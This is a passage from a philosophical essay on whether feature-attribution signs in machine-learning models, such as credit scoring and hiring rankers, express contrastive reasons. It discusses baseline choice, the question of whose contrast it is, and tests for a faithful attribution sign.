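An analyst can separate the two effects by using a baseline that differs from the case only in the feature in question. Any remaining dependence on the baseline then comes from that feature's alternative value. In the linear credit score, the other features make no difference to income's attribution, so its sign reverses only because of contrast. File age in Sudjianto and Burakov's simulated credit records, however, is an example of holism, because the direction of its effect depended on how much credit the applicant used.

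Holists don't have to be contrastivists. They can say that, when the price is rising, the chance of a profit is simply a reason to hold the share. So a sign that reverses because features interact is not evidence that reasons are contrastive.

### Whose contrast it is

The most serious objection to the analogy is that the contrast may come from the person asking and not from the system. A credit model can score an applicant's file without comparing it with the $40,000 earner's, and the analyst introduces that comparison later. The plus sign for income might then reflect the analyst's interests without revealing anything the system weighed.

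Some researchers make the contrast depend on who is asking, as Watson does by selecting references to suit the user's aims. *Explanation for Whom?* starts by observing that a developer and a regulator can read the same attribution plot and disagree about whether it explains anything. Khalifa, in *Contrastive explanations as social accounts*, suggests that a research community's projects and accepted theories help determine which contrasts are worth explaining.

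Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, takes a position between the two extremes. On this view, the contrast narrows down the information the questioner wants, but the questioner can't also decide what counts as a correct answer, which has to draw on facts about the predictor. For example, someone who asks "Why did Adam eat the apple?" with the stress on "Adam" wants to know why Adam, and not someone else, ate it. A good answer might be that nobody else was there. With the stress on "apple", the questioner wants to know why Adam chose that food, and a good answer might be that he is on a diet.

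This answers part of the objection. The analyst chooses to compare $50,000 with $40,000, but the model determines the result, which is +2 for anyone who makes that comparison.

However, Räz argues that not all explanations are contrastive. If a predictor is simple enough, describing the whole predictor explains its output, and the answers to particular contrastive questions follow from that description. An applicant who knows that the score rises by 2 points for every $10,000 can work out both the +2 and the −4. The underlying fact about the model is its coefficient, which involves no baseline. This resembles what Snedegar calls shallow contrastivism, in which the language is contrastive but the underlying facts are not.

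A fixed contrast can also exclude questions worth asking. Räz points out that comparing inputs treats the model as given, but a refused loan applicant may want to know why the lender used this model rather than another that might have approved them.

Contrastivists about reasons must also explain where the alternatives come from when nobody states them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Contrastivism* lists several possible sources, including the question under discussion, the speaker's intentions and the situation of the person whose reasons they are. It also describes Andrew Jordan's objection that a good person with a sick pet simply takes it to the vet without considering any alternative, so the reasons for going do not seem relative to alternatives. According to the encyclopedia, this is a problem only if the alternatives must be ones the person considers.

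We can give the same reply for a model that uses no baseline. The questioner can supply the contrast, and the resulting claim can still be true. But we then can't say that the contrast shows how the system itself compared things. That would require a system whose own operation includes the comparison.

Classifiers and language models come closer, because they score every option and their behaviour depends only on the differences between the logits. A model that always picks the most probable option picks A because A's logit is higher than B's and every other option's. The foil is then an option the model scored, even if a person chooses which one to ask about. The baseline for the features still comes from outside the model.

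The two contrasts coincide when a system chooses among cases. Suppose a hiring system selects the candidate with the highest score. If it selects x over r, then r is both the rejected option and a natural baseline. The attributions divide f(x) − f(r), the score difference that decided the choice, among the features, and swapping the candidates turns each point in favour of x into a point against r. This is the use of attributions that comes closest to contrastive reasons. But if features interact, the attributions could still form a cycle, with experience counting for x over r, for r over s and for s over x.

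A bare score is harder to fit into this picture. When the bike-rental model predicted 210 rentals, it did not reject 151 or any other number. An analyst might hope to find a contrast in the decision that follows a score, such as a lender's rule to approve anyone who scores at least t. The margin for approval over refusal is then f(x) − t. But comparing the applicant's margin with the baseline's gives

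[f(x) − t] − [f(b) − t] = f(x) − f(b)

The threshold cancels out, so naming the two options, approve and refuse, does not help determine the baseline, which the lender or the applicant still has to choose.

### Tests for a faithful sign

A sign can still report a contrast accurately when the contrast comes from the person asking, provided that it passes some checks.

That person should name the comparison before anyone calculates the attributions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an extreme example of what can otherwise go wrong. If the only relevant alternative is to burn down a neighbour's house with her inside, a contrastivist has to say that you ought to burn it down while she is at work. That alternative is not relevant in ordinary life, so the conclusion does not follow. Similarly, a lender could make almost any income look like a strength by comparing it with no income.

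Merrick and Taly give a realistic example of how the choice of comparison group affects attributions. A model trained on Lending Club data gave a high-income borrower a default score of 0.28, which led to rejection under the lender's assumed threshold. Against all applicants, the attributions for credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio were all 0.00. Against accepted applicants, they were +0.02, +0.02 and +0.03, so each counted towards rejection. Either set is legitimate if someone asked for that comparison, but a lender who saw both first could pick the more convenient one. *We need to explain our explanations* proposes a standard card on which analysts disclose such choices, and guidelines for translating people's questions into settings.

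The comparison must also use an outcome or input that is possible for the system. A lender that offers no secured loans cannot have preferred an ordinary loan to a secured one, and a baseline with no height and no weight is not a person the model could assess. Records that combine feature values from the case and the baseline need checking too, since the sign may depend on how the model happens to treat impossible records.

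Resampling the references should leave the sign unchanged. Even if it does, the analyst should check what share of the individual comparisons are positive, in case positive and negative values have cancelled out.

Recoding the data should not change the sign either, as long as the analyst translates the baseline into the new codes. For observational attributions, the analyst should also check whether adding or removing redundant columns changes the sign. Kumar and colleagues warn that two fairness audits of effectively the same model could produce different numbers if only one includes a column that duplicates a sensitive feature.

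Finally, direct queries should confirm the sign. For an attribution against a single baseline, two queries are especially useful. One gives the case the baseline's value for the feature, and the other gives the baseline the case's value. The analyst can then check whether the case's value does better both times. With two features, the Baseline Shapley attribution is the average of these two effects. The queries give the following results for the three investors.

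| Comparison | Effect at the first investor's price change | Effect at the second investor's price change | Attribution of shareholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| x against r (2 shares or 1) | −1 | +3 | +1 |
| r against s (1 share or 0) | +3 | −1 | +1 |
| s against x (0 shares or 2) | +2 | +2 | +2 |

Only the last sign passes the test, so the cycle disappears. In more complicated models, the test does not rule out every cycle. Three voters can each have a consistent ranking and still produce majorities for A over B, B over C and C over A, and three sets of circumstances can combine in the same way. With more than two features, the analyst also has to check the hybrids in between, because the effect may reverse at one of them.

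When the queries disagree, the two effects are more informative than their average. Investor x would learn more from knowing that the second share lost $1 at x's price change and would have earned $3 at r's than from knowing only that the average effect was +$1.
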